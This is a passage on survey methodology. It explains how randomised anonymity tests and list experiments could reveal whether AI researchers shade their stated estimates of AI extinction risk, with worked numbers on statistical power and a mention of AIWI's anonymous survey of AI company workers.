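Survey organisers could measure the effect of publicity by telling a random half of respondents that they will publish only totals, and the other half that they will print each person's estimate beside their name. If 40% of the anonymous group and 30% of the named group gave at least a 10% chance of extinction, publicity would have lowered the share by 10 percentage points.

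If the invitation to such a test mentions publication, some people will refuse to start, and a difference between the groups could come from who took part. It is better to assign people to groups after they have begun and count how many in each group then leave. The same timing would also suit a test of the wish to please the organisers, who could identify themselves to half the respondents only at the end. Grace's different logos could not separate that wish from a change in who took part, because people saw the logos before deciding whether to reply.

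A survey the size of the 2023 AI Impacts one, which had about 2,700 answers to its main risk question, could reliably detect a difference of around 5 percentage points between two groups of equal size. With 44 respondents, as in Bensinger's survey, the difference would have to be about 40 points to be reliably detected.

Comparing named and anonymous answers cannot show whether the anonymous ones are honest. A list experiment comes closer, because respondents never directly state their opinion on the sensitive question. Half the respondents see four harmless statements, such as "I reviewed a conference paper this year" and "I have changed research area since my PhD". The other half see the same four and a fifth, "I think there is at least a 10% chance that AI will cause human extinction". Respondents in both groups report how many of the statements are true of them, but not which ones.

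Suppose the first group reports an average of 1.9 true statements and the second an average of 2.3. The groups are alike except for the extra statement, so the difference of 0.4 means about 40% of respondents agree with it. The organisers can then ask the first group about extinction directly. If only 30% report at least a 10% chance, about a quarter of those who hold that view are hiding it. If 50% do, some people are overstating their concern.

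The method protects individuals well, because a count of three does not show whether extinction was one of the three. A count of five does, so organisers choose harmless statements that few people would all accept or all reject. The method also depends on people counting the other statements the same way when the fifth is added. It cannot stop determined campaigners from answering falsely, since they can add one to their count as easily as they can write a false percentage.

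The protection makes the estimate less precise, because the harmless statements add random variation. If individual counts typically differ from the average by about one, a list experiment with 2,700 respondents would have a margin of error of about 7.5 percentage points, compared with less than 3 points for a direct question to half of them. The experiment could detect that many respondents shade their answers, but would probably miss the effect if only a modest share did.

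The published accounts of the AI Impacts, UCL, Bensinger and NLP surveys describe neither test, though someone may have tried one on AI researchers in less prominent work. AIWI, a group that studies how employees raise concerns about AI, is trying to reduce the pressure on company staff in its current anonymous survey of workers at six leading AI companies. It tells respondents that it will not rank the companies, so their answers will not help or harm their employers. Because everyone gets this reassurance, the results will not show how much it changes the answers. The survey could measure that by withholding the reassurance from a random half of respondents.
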